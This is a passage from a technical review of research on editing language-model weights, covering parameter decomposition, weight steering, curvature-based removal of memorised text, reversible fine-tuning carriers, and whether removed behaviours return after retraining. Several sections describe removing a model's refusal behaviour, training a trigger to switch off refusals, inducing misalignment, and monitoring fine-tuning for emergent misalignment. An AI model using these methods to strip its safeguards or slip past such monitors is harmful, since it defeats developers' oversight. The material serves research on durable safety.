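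The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders, which are related to SAEs and predict an MLP's output from a few active features. When they replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, while standard transcoders are trained to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, some beat VPD, raising the loss by 0.23 compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

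Those better transcoders had trained on clean input from the original model, and the loss rose by around 3 when each one instead received input altered by the transcoders below it. VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under every condition. This robustness is an advantage for editing, since any edit changes the input that later layers receive.

Many of the pieces are easy to interpret. One responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another to the word "it". To test this more systematically, the researchers gave a language model several passages on which a piece is active and one on which it isn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model did about as well with pieces as with standard transcoder features once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

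Increasing the number of available pieces eightfold hardly changed how many VPD used. Transcoders used nearly all their available features, and many of the new ones were narrower copies of old ones. A behaviour is harder for a developer to delete when it is spread across many overlapping pieces.

But the pieces differ from one run to the next. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a piece and its closest match in another run was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for randomly initialised pieces. For the write directions alone, it was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for standard transcoders. They suspect that a network can be split in many equally good ways. If so, a list of a model's pieces is one possible description of it, and another run might give an editor different pieces to work with.

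A single piece can have a specific effect on the model's output. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 55%. Deleting one piece lowers this to 16%, deleting another lowers it to 24%, and deleting both lowers it to 5%. The model then predicts other closing symbols such as ")" instead. A set of 14 pieces can predict the bracket with all the others turned off, but it fails when an adversary chooses which others to leave on. The full computation therefore involves many more pieces.

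### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

For their first edit, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The model has to recognise the context, because most colons are not the eyes of an emoticon and should not be followed by "o".

They found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and little else. They chose one, kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with the direction that makes the model predict "o":

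new W = old W − uvᵀ + αovᵀ

Here o is the unit-length direction for the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. For this piece, α is negative because v · x is negative on emoticons. In the two-by-two example, the same kind of edit could change the pirate piece's write direction from (1, −1) to (1, 1). Pirate speech would then produce (2, 2), while sums would still produce (4, 4).

The edit made "o" much more likely after the eyes of an emoticon. The researchers measured side effects by how much the model's predictions changed on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, and on text from the whole dataset where the piece isn't needed. They compared the edit with LoRA adapters on the same matrix, trained to predict "o" after the eyes and keep the surrounding predictions unchanged.

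With 10 training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the side effects as "similarly low" and mentions "a performance gap" only in brackets, which understates LoRA's advantage with 947 examples.

Bushnaq and colleagues caution that they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces that dealt only with emoticons, and that they used the first editing technique they tried. They think the method is more promising where good training examples are hard to find. This experiment doesn't test that case, because they used the piece itself to find the emoticons for LoRA's training data.

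### Removing German with a single number

In August 2026, a Goodfire researcher tried a more restricted kind of edit on the same model. Instead of rewriting a piece, the researcher fixed its read and write directions and trained only its strength:

W = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Every m starts at 1, which gives the original model. Fine-tuning can then raise or lower the strength of a chosen piece, or make it negative, but it can't create a new piece.

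The researcher tried to destroy the model's ability to predict German, its best language after English, without harming its English. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of log 50,277, or about 10.83. The researcher aimed to raise the loss on German to that level while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1, and compared this approach with rank-1 LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices. The adapters together have about 55,000 trainable numbers.

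The first attempt trained the strengths of the 16 pieces that seemed most related to German. With very little German text, this did less damage to English than LoRA. As the amount of German text grew, LoRA matched and then outperformed it.

The researcher then noticed a mistake in the instructions for the AI agent running the experiment, which said to preserve English but didn't mention other languages. Both methods had often damaged or destroyed the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The labels on the 16 pieces suggested why, since most referred to foreign languages in general and one referred only to German.

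Training only that piece worked better. Adjusting a single number, the piece's strength, brought the loss on German to chance level after about 4 German tokens, while English stayed within the limit. LoRA needed 32 tokens at both rank 1 and rank 4. The best solution made the strength negative, so the piece pushed predictions in the opposite direction whenever it detected German. Making the piece much stronger also ruined performance on German but did more harm elsewhere.

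The one-number edit left French and Spanish almost untouched, even though the training objective did not mention them. A rank-1 LoRA adapter confined to the same matrix did not, so the benefit came from the piece itself and not only from the matrix it was in. This is the experiment's most encouraging result for selective learning, because developers cannot list every ability that fine-tuning should preserve.

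However, the edit did damage Italian. The researcher looked again at the text that activates the piece and found that the piece responds to Italian as well as German. The label was wrong, or at least incomplete, and the edit affected everything the piece did, including what the label left out.

The figure of 4 tokens also leaves out most of the German text used. VPD had already processed plenty of German while finding the pieces, and the labelling had used German passages to identify this piece. The researcher admits that this is "cheating" in a sense. A fair comparison of the total resources used would include the decomposition, although a developer who planned many edits could reuse the same decomposition for all of them.

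As in the Spanish experiment with Selective Gradient Masking, a high loss does not prove that the knowledge is gone. The original piece is still in the weights with its sign reversed, and setting its multiplier back to 1 would restore it.

The experiment also has no comparison with an SAE, which would have seen plenty of German text during its own training and might have a German feature with a better label. The researcher considered the comparison difficult because an SAE feature is a direction in the activations and doesn't specify a change to the weights. Subtracting a fixed German direction whenever the model runs would affect English text too. But one could project an SAE's German direction φ out of everything that a matrix writes:

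new W = W − φφᵀW

This is also a rank-one change to the weights, and it has no effect on inputs for which the matrix's output has no component along φ. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the result depends on splitting the weights and how much on having a direction for German, however it was found.

German is probably an easier target than pirate speech, since most German words don't occur in English. A pirate accent uses mostly English words, so the model would have to recognise it from context. The emoticon edit is closer to the pirate case, because a colon also has several uses, but it involved only one predicted token.

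### Labels, cost and scale

The Italian mistake is one of several. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the 10,000 most active pieces in up to eight words each, after seeing at most 30 passages per piece. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that it had missed the role of two pieces that respond to tokens near the start of a text. For other pieces, it couldn't identify a role and gave labels such as "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern". A developer therefore can't tell from a label alone what deleting a piece will change.

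The decomposition took a lot of compute for such a small model. The paper's training settings imply that VPD processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the original model, and each step involved extra passes for the adversary. Going by its stated dimensions, the network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the original model.

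In the LessWrong post *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the developers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but in the paper itself they expect larger models to need better adversaries, better importance predictions and more efficient code. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe decomposing a large model as costly and risky in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They propose splitting only the weights that process chosen inputs, and leaving one large piece to handle everything else. They extracted a smaller model from a four-layer language model to handle only CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages.

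A developer could use this targeted version on pirate texts alone, but would have to know about the pirate problem first. Methods that find a weight change by comparing two models or measuring curvature also avoid splitting the whole network.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a different form of parameter decomposition to weights from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, with up to 36,864 pieces and 2 billion tokens of training text. The largest of these models has over 100 times as many parameters as the 67-million-parameter model that VPD split. Size alone is therefore no longer a reason to dismiss the approach, but the emoticon and German edits were both made on the 67-million-parameter model, which can barely write coherent text.

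Some behaviours may be hard to isolate at any size. VPD separates circuits by when the model needs them, so two circuits that are always active together look like one. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one of the developers accepts that the method would struggle if a layer had many circuits that were active on every token. If a model talks like a pirate only in some conversations, VPD can use the difference between conversations to try to isolate the accent. If the model does it in every sentence, the accent might be inseparable from other things the model always does, such as writing grammatical English.

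Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest using the pieces during training, which would be closer to McGrath's plan. Each piece is a direction in weight space, so one could measure how much a training update strengthens or weakens it. An SAE has too many directions to split a gradient uniquely, but VPD has only about 10,000 pieces for 28 million weights, so the part of an update that lies along the pieces would normally split in only one way. The rest of the update would contain anything the model learns for which it has no piece yet.

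They have not tested this. The German experiment comes closest because it trains only the strengths of chosen pieces, but such training can only adjust what the model already has. It might weaken an existing pirate accent, but it could not teach arithmetic to a model that has no pieces for it. The researcher who ran the experiment suggests letting training build new pieces from the read and write directions of old ones. A developer could then specify which parts a new skill may use, and gradient descent would determine the details.

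## Can a behaviour be removed from the weights without splitting up the whole network?

Splitting up even a small language model with VPD takes a lot of compute, but a developer who wants to remove one behaviour may not need a full list of the model's parts. Contrastive weight steering compares two fine-tuned copies of a model to find a single direction in the weights. Curvature-based editing deletes the parts of a weight matrix that matter to few texts. Loss-Constrained Dual Descent concentrates the changes made by fine-tuning in fewer weights, so that a developer can switch them off.

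### Subtracting one model from another

Weight steering grew out of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which introduced the task vector:

τ = fine-tuned weights − original weights

Adding τ to a model's weights makes it better at the task, and subtracting τ makes it worse. To reduce toxic language, for example, one fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting τ from the original weights.

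A task vector contains everything a fine-tuned copy of the model learned, including things the developer wants to keep. Suppose one direction in weight space stands for arithmetic and another for pirate speech, and training a copy on sums written in pirate speech moves its weights by (3, 4). Subtracting this vector would remove arithmetic along with pirate speech. If training a second copy on the same sums in plain English moves its weights by (3, 0), the difference between the copies is (0, 4), which is only the pirate speech.

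Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger turned this into a general method in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025). They fine-tune one copy towards a behaviour (θ⁺) and another towards its opposite (θ⁻), then compute

w = θ⁺ − θ⁻

new weights = old weights + α × w

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. Whatever both copies learned, such as subject matter and answer format, tends to cancel, much as shared content cancels in GRADIEND. In the pirate example, the developer would not need w, because the plain-English copy already behaves as intended. The method is more useful when a developer can write a small set of contrasting examples and apply w to a model trained on other data.

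Fierro and Roger used weight steering to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment. They report that its effects often carried over to new kinds of prompt better than those of activation steering before general abilities declined. Fine-tuning on other tasks had made models more sycophantic and less likely to refuse requests. Weight steering also partly reversed both changes while keeping the gains on those tasks.

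### A test on refusals

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tested the method independently at the company Lexsi Labs. They trained one copy of each model to answer harmful prompts with a refusal and the other to answer the same prompts with an offer to help. These are the results for Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT and requests about crime:

| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
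|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 0.4% |
| Activation steering | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| Weight steering, α = 1 | 83.6% | 2.2% |
| Weight steering, α = 1.5 | 96.0% | 7.8% |
| Weight steering, α = 2 | 99.2% | 42.0% |
| Refusal-trained copy on its own | 99.8% | 57.0% |

Weight steering was far more selective than activation steering here, but it became less selective at higher α. For unqualified medical advice, raising α from 1 to 1.5 increased refusals of harmful requests from 47.2% to 89.0%, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests from 4.2% to 40.2%.

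Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the poor result in the last row partly to the missing contrast. But they could tune the strength α for the others, while the refusal-trained copy has a fixed strength. On medical advice, weight steering with α = 2 refused 89.2% of harmless requests, compared with 83.4% for the refusal-trained copy, and both refused about 99% of harmful ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the contrast helps. A fair comparison would also scale down the weight change in the refusal-trained copy.

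The training data may explain why both edits spread to harmless requests. Neither copy was trained on harmless prompts, so the data had no examples of where refusal should stop. The difference between the copies may represent "refuse" more than "refuse requests about crime".

Kasliwal and colleagues' own variant edits only the 15–20% of MLP output channels that seem most important for refusal. On crime prompts, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 15.4% to 2.6%, while the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed similar. The two versions also trained for different lengths of time, so the choice of channels may not explain the whole improvement.

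A cleaner test trained the lowest-ranked channels with the same settings. On the same prompts, the edited Llama model refused 65.0% of harmful requests, compared with 83.6% for the top-ranked channels and 42.2% for the unedited model. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 79.8%, 90.8% and 34.8%. Channels that seemed unimportant for refusal could still learn much of it. Each setting had only one run.

Even the restricted edit changed behaviour outside its category. After the crime edit, Llama refused 97.5% of sexual requests and related prompts on another benchmark, up from 67.5%. That may be welcome in a safety filter, but it would be a serious fault in a method meant to change only one behaviour.

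### How much else a subtraction removes

The strength of the edit matters for ordinary task vectors too. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) took task vectors from one image model and subtracted versions of them from another. At full strength, accuracy fell by an average of 35.2 percentage points on the unwanted task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on two control tasks. At half strength, it fell by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on the controls. Past full strength, accuracy on the unwanted task and the controls declined at the same rate, so a stronger edit damaged the model generally. Near complete removal, the last eight-point drop on the unwanted task came with a 25-point drop on a control task.

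A developer who has no opposite behaviour to train on can compare unrelated task vectors to find what they share. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) removes the part that a toxicity vector shares with other task vectors, then subtracts the rest from the model's weights. When the researchers used more vectors for comparison, performance on control tasks declined more slowly as they strengthened the edit.

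*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) extends the test to robots. It subtracts the vector for one skill from a model that controls a robot with several skills, and looks for the smallest subtraction strength at which the robot never succeeds at that skill. The method suppressed the chosen skill more reliably than it preserved the others.

### Watching the weights during training

The same direction can help a developer monitor fine-tuning. If Δ is the change in the weights so far and w is a direction for "evil", their cosine similarity

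(Δ · w) ÷ (|Δ| × |w|)

shows how closely training is following that direction. Fierro and Roger found preliminary evidence that this measure can detect emergent misalignment. It could be especially useful for rare behaviour, because a model might misbehave too seldom for a test with a few hundred prompts to catch it. But the developer has to choose the behaviour in advance, and a low similarity doesn't rule out misalignment along another direction, like the new route that training found around BLOCK-EM.

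*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a way to monitor models without first specifying which behaviour to look for. It applies singular value decomposition to the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, keeps the directions that account for most of the change, and uses them to monitor or steer the model. The method assumes that the largest changes are the ones that matter, which was only partly true in BLOCK-EM.

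A developer can also monitor activations. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moved four models' activations along seven directions related to alignment. Across 468 saved versions of the models, their monitors missed 1.8% of the misaligned ones and gave false alarms on 2.0% of the others. They caution that a monitor may need to be recalibrated for a different training setup.

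### Removing the weights that few texts use

Language models can memorise long passages of their training data. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, can reproduce almost the whole first Harry Potter book from its opening words (Goodfire, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*). In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire look for a general sign of memorisation in the weights, so that they can remove memorised passages without listing them.

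The sign they use is curvature, the sensitivity of the loss to a change in the weights. If the weights move a small distance d from a low point,

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × d²

Even a small change to the weights along some directions spoils the recitation of a memorised passage, so those directions have very high curvature on that passage. Averaged over many texts, however, their curvature can be lower than that of directions every text uses. Suppose a direction that supports grammar has a curvature of 1 on every text, while a direction that stores one passage has a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on 999 other texts. The average is then 1 for the grammar direction and 0.1 for the passage direction. Low average curvature is therefore a sign that few texts depend on a direction.

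Computing the curvature for every combination of weights would be impossible in a large model. Merullo and colleagues use K-FAC, an approximation closely related to the one in Gradient Atoms. For each weight matrix, they process about 20 million tokens and find the main directions v of its inputs, and the main directions u of the gradients at its output. Each v has a number μ for the average squared size of the inputs along it, and each u has a similar number λ for the gradients. The matrix is then a sum of rank-one parts:

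W = sum over all pairs i, j of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

curvature of part (i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

These parts have the same form as VPD's pieces, but they come directly from averages and need no training.

The edit ranks the parts by curvature, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the λs are 5 and 1 and the μs are 10 and 1, the four parts have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1. The first alone exceeds 60% of the total of 66, so the edit keeps it and sets the other three to zero.

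Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B. They gave the model 64 tokens from each of a set of training passages and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could finish famous quotations. They compared their method with two others. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. The other method deletes the smallest parts of a singular value decomposition, without using curvature.

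| Edit | Passages recited exactly | Quotations finished exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The curvature edit raised the loss by about 0.18, a noticeable cost.

The quotations are the more important test because none of the methods had used them. The curvature and singular value edits both suppressed far more quotations than BalancedSubnet did. But the singular value edit did almost as well as the curvature edit, so curvature may not be essential to the result at this model size. The curvature edit had a larger advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, which still finished 27.7% of quotations exactly after that edit, compared with 39.6% after the singular value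 edit. The curvature method doesn't train on memorised text, but the researchers used some to choose which layers to edit and how strongly.

The edit also left some memorised text partly intact. The network still reproduced 8.8% of the passages nearly word for word. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 10% of its images given random labels that it could only memorise. After the edit, the classifier gave the wrong training label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

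### The cost to facts and arithmetic

Memorisation in a language model is often useful, and the edit removes much of the useful kind too. These are some of OLMo-2 7B's scores before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Trivia with a source to read | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
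| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

The model kept most of its logical reasoning but got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, with the largest losses on rare facts. It named a country's largest city about as well as before, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% from its original level.

In one school maths problem, the edited model reasoned correctly that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Inputs from arithmetic problems activate the low-curvature parts unusually strongly, which fits the drop in scores. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised the sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that little other text uses, because curvature would be low in both cases.

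The method also doesn't let a developer choose which memories to remove. The edited 7-billion-parameter model still continued the first words of the first Harry Potter book with "Privet Drive" and much of the original sentence, but it no longer produced the line of *Macbeth* that follows "Double, double toil and trouble". A developer worried about copyright would want to remove the Harry Potter text and keep *Macbeth*. Goodfire admits that the edit can damage wanted abilities such as arithmetic, and suggests training them back in afterwards.

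### Compressing what fine-tuning changed

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, start with an ordinary fine-tuned model and reorganise the changes. They write the weights as

W = original weights + M ⊙ ΔW

where ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, M is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Every row and column of a matrix has a gate, and an entry of ΔW survives only if both its gates are open. If half the rows and half the columns are open, a quarter of the changes remain.

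Loss-Constrained Dual Descent trains the gates and ΔW together to

minimise the number of open gates, subject to task loss ≤ ε

The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below the limit ε and decreases when the loss exceeds it. Training the weight changes ΔW as well as the gates lets the behaviour move into the weights that remain. In one test, this method removed 81% of the mask, while training the gates alone removed 28–34%. Lin and colleagues call the surviving changes a "carrier".

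They tested three behaviours: answering "I don't know" to everything, refusing harmful requests, and writing like Shakespeare. To switch a behaviour off without editing the weights, they put 20 vectors, called the "trigger", in front of the prompt. Training adjusts the trigger until the carrier's activations and the model's predictions resemble the original model's.

| Behaviour and model | Mask removed | Original | Fine-tuned | Carrier only | With trigger |
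|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", DeepSeek 8B | 73% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| "I don't know", Mistral 7B | 77% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, DeepSeek 8B | 81% | 47.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 56.5% |
| Refusal, Mistral 7B | 59% | 25.5% | 100% | 97.5% | 69% |
| Shakespeare (0–5), DeepSeek 8B | 55% | 0.01 | 1.73 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Shakespeare (0–5), Mistral 7B | 50% | 0.07 | 1.75 | 1.18 | 0.07 |

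Shakespearean style is the closest of these to a pirate accent, and it gave the worst results. Across four models, the carrier kept only a third to two thirds of the style score. The trigger then removed the style but also damaged general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, DeepSeek's score fell from 55.4% to 37.4% and Mistral's from 55.4% to 42.3%.

### Is the carrier necessary?

A carrier is sufficient if the behaviour works with nothing else changed, and necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. The "carrier only" column tests sufficiency. Lin and colleagues say the carrier is necessary "by construction", because all other weights have their original values and closing the remaining gates restores the original model exactly.

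This is true, but it shows necessity only in a weak sense, because undoing every change made by any fine-tuning run restores the original model, just as deleting a LoRA adapter does. Restoring the model doesn't show that the carrier holds only the intended behaviour, or that the original model had no other way to produce that behaviour.

The experiments trained the same kind of trigger for carrier models and for ordinary fine-tuned models. In all six comparisons, the carrier model's predictions were closer to the original model's. For refusals in Vicuna-7B, the remaining difference (measured by KL divergence) was 0.014 with the carrier and about 0.3 without it. In Mistral, the carrier made less difference, with values of 1.28 with it and 1.42 without it.

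These results suggest that concentrating the changes makes them easier to reverse. They are weaker evidence that the trigger works by switching off the carrier. Triggers trained only on the model's predictions, without using the carrier's activations, did better in three of the six cases and equally well in another. Lin and colleagues also don't report how close each model was to the original before the trigger was applied, so some carrier models may already have been closer to it.

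Easy reversal is a risk when the behaviour is a safeguard. An attacker with access to the weights could train a trigger that switches off refusals. Behaviours carried by fewer weights were easier to reverse, so Lin and colleagues suggest spreading safety training across the network or not releasing the compressed models.

### What each method can single out

Contrastive weight steering suits the pirate problem best, because a developer can write the same sums in both voices. But w contains every consistent difference between the two sets of examples. If the pirate answers are also longer, subtracting w will remove the accent but also shorten the model's answers.

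Curvature can't identify an accent, because it separates computations that many texts share from those that few texts need, and an accent could belong to either group. Based on the evidence from OLMo-2, the edit would probably damage the arithmetic, which the developer wants to keep.

Loss-Constrained Dual Descent separates what a model learned during fine-tuning from what it had learned before. If the model were fine-tuned on sums answered in a pirate accent, the carrier, which is the component that stores what fine-tuning added, would hold both the sums and the accent, so switching it off would remove both.

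## Do removed behaviours return when the model is trained again?

A model that no longer talks like a pirate may still have most of the weights that produced pirate speech. Researchers call a behaviour suppressed when it has stopped but a little training could bring it back. Removal means that the model is no closer to the behaviour than one that never learned it. A model with a suppressed behaviour and one that never learned it can give the same answers, so the usual test is to train both further and compare how fast the behaviour appears.

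A model can relearn a removed behaviour faster than a new model learns it, as an example with two weights shows. Let the strength of a pirate accent be u × v, where u detects a chance to use pirate speech and v turns it into words, and let the loss on pirate text be ½(1 − uv)². A fully trained model has u = v = 1. Setting v to 0 stops the accent but leaves u intact. A model never trained on pirate text might have u = v = 0.1, which gives an accent of 0.01, so neither model sounds like a pirate. With a step size of 0.1, five steps of training on pirate text raise the accent to 0.44 in the edited model but only to 0.03 in the new one. The edited model passes 0.9 after 15 steps and the new one after 34. The edited model relearns v quickly because the gradient for v is proportional to u, which is still large.

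The purpose of the later training also matters. Some tests train on the unwanted material itself, as someone trying to restore the behaviour would. This is mainly a risk when outsiders can train the model, for instance because the developer has published its weights. Other tests use ordinary data that a customer might choose for an unrelated purpose. Such training can bring the behaviour back without anyone intending it, as it did with the forgotten author names in the experiment by Yoon, Hong and colleagues.

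### Identical answers, different histories

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's outputs can ever show that removal is complete. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its next-token probabilities in both languages were almost identical to the oracle's. No unlearning method could do better, judging by the model's outputs. A third network, starting from random weights, learned to match the oracle in the same way.

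Next, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the model that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened with small models that were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

Both students had the same teacher and ended up with nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from the weights they started with. This suggests the hypothesis that a removal lasts if the knowledge never entered the weights that remain. Gradient routing is a good way to test this because it is designed to keep the knowledge out of those weights from the beginning.

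### Retraining routed models

The first results, from Cloud and colleagues, were modest. They took models that were supposed to have forgotten stories about forests and retrained them on 64 such stories. They compared routing with other methods, including RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted text. When every forest story had a label, RMU raised the loss on forest stories the most, but retraining undid most of the increase. The routed model kept a higher forest loss than the RMU model, but it was also worse at stories in general. After a correction for this general weakness, the two were equally durable, and a model trained on filtered data did better than either. Combining routing with RMU worked better than either alone.

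This version of routing acted only on selected tokens and in some layers, so forest stories still trained much of the network that remained after deletion. If the hypothesis is right, that would explain the weak result. The hypothesis also fits the results when labels were missing: the filtered model learned from the unlabelled forest stories as if they were ordinary text, and the routed model withstood retraining better.

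Selective Gradient Masking keeps unwanted text away from the general weights more strictly, and its results were much stronger. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from their Wikipedia models, then fine-tuned all the weights on a mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps until the biology loss had fallen to that of an ordinary model trained on everything:

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
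|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

Based on the dataset's stated size, the original training text had about 137 million biology tokens. The routed model therefore needed about two thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had seen, and the RMU model needed about a tenth as much.

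The routed model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered ones, which could itself slow relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues also retrained filtered models from earlier checkpoints whose general loss matched the routed model's. In the later stages of retraining, the routed model recovered at the same rate as the weakly filtered one. The masking is therefore probably about as durable as the weak filter, and general damage may partly explain why it tied with the strict filter.

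Roland and colleagues ran a smaller test on their 800-million-parameter models. They fine-tuned each one on 512 passages from a removed field. These came to about half a million tokens, a little over 1% of the field's original training data. Models made with GRAM, LoRA adapters and data filtering all resisted relearning the field, but those treated with MaxEnt did not. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted text. It seemed to work well before the retraining, but afterwards the model recovered to near the level of an ordinary model trained on all the data.

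The LoRA result is expected because the researchers trained the adapters on top of a network that had never seen the specialist fields. Deleting the adapters therefore leaves a filtered model. GRAM's result is more informative because virology text updated its general weights in half of the virology batches. The knowledge had many chances to enter those weights, yet GRAM's removal was about as durable as filtering.

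The hypothesis is therefore too strict as stated. The virology module was active in all of those batches, and absorption may have left the general weights with little to learn. Whether a removed ability returns seems to depend on how much of it the remaining weights hold, not on whether they were ever exposed to the data. Nobody has measured this directly. The routing studies are also not independent of one another or of the Korean experiment, since Alex Cloud is an author of all four papers.

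Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited adversary, and they expect that much more data or compute would partly restore the removed abilities, even in filtered models. Larger models recovered less, but some of this trend comes from the test's design, because they used the same 512 passages at every size, which is a smaller share of the missing text for a larger model.

GRAM's durability also depends on deleting the module, not just switching it off. Raising a module's multiplier from 0 to 1 restores the ability without any training, so a developer who publishes the weights would have to delete the module first.

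### When the behaviour returns but the edit remains

Edits to a finished model start from weights that already contain the behaviour. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested how such edits survive routine training that nobody designed to reverse them. They found the direction d that makes a chat model refuse and projected it out of every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, replacing W with W − ddᵀW. For two of the five models, they removed only part of it, with a strength chosen for each layer. They then trained all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers in which about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used a different set of prompts and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. The table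 shows how often each model refused harmful requests:

| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF. The abstract attributes such differences partly to the training algorithm, but the two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

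The study did not include a model that had never learned to refuse, which would be the proper comparison for telling suppression from removal. But one refusal in a thousand answers is little to learn from, so the edited models probably still had most of what they needed to refuse.

A second edit shortened the models' answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61. The average was 69 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after RLHF. OpenOrca has few examples that specifically oppose short answers, and Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit fades to the extent that later training works against it. The result for SOLAR is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because supervised fine-tuning lengthened its answers from 72 tokens to 128, slightly above their original length.

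The weights themselves hardly moved back. Across all 20 runs, training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even where refusals had largely returned.

A removed behaviour can return because an edit blocks one route to it, and further training can open another. Suppose a harmful request makes a matrix write (2, 1) to the residual stream, where the first number is the component along the refusal direction. A later layer multiplies these numbers by the weights (1, 0), which gives a refusal strength of 2. After the edit, the matrix writes (0, 1) and the strength is 0. If fine-tuning then changes the later weights to (1, 2), the strength is 2 again, although the edited matrix has not changed. Features return in much the same way during a single training run when a developer blocks their usual direction.

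The refusal direction itself could also become active again even if training reverses little of the edit. A matrix W writes along d through a row of weights, dᵀW, and the edit deletes the whole row, including weights unrelated to harmful requests. Suppose this row was (100, 1), where the first input is active on ordinary text and the second only on harmful requests. Changing the deleted row from (0, 0) to (0, 1) would fully restore the response to harmful requests but reverse only 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, of the edit by the measure that Glass and colleagues use.

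Their other measurements are compatible with this second route. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the refusal direction as along random directions, but mostly in a pattern unlike the deleted one. Glass and colleagues favour the idea that refusals no longer depend on the original direction. They could test this by removing that direction again after fine-tuning, but they have not done so. In either case, checking that an edit is still in the weights doesn't show that it still works.

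### Nadaf's three edits

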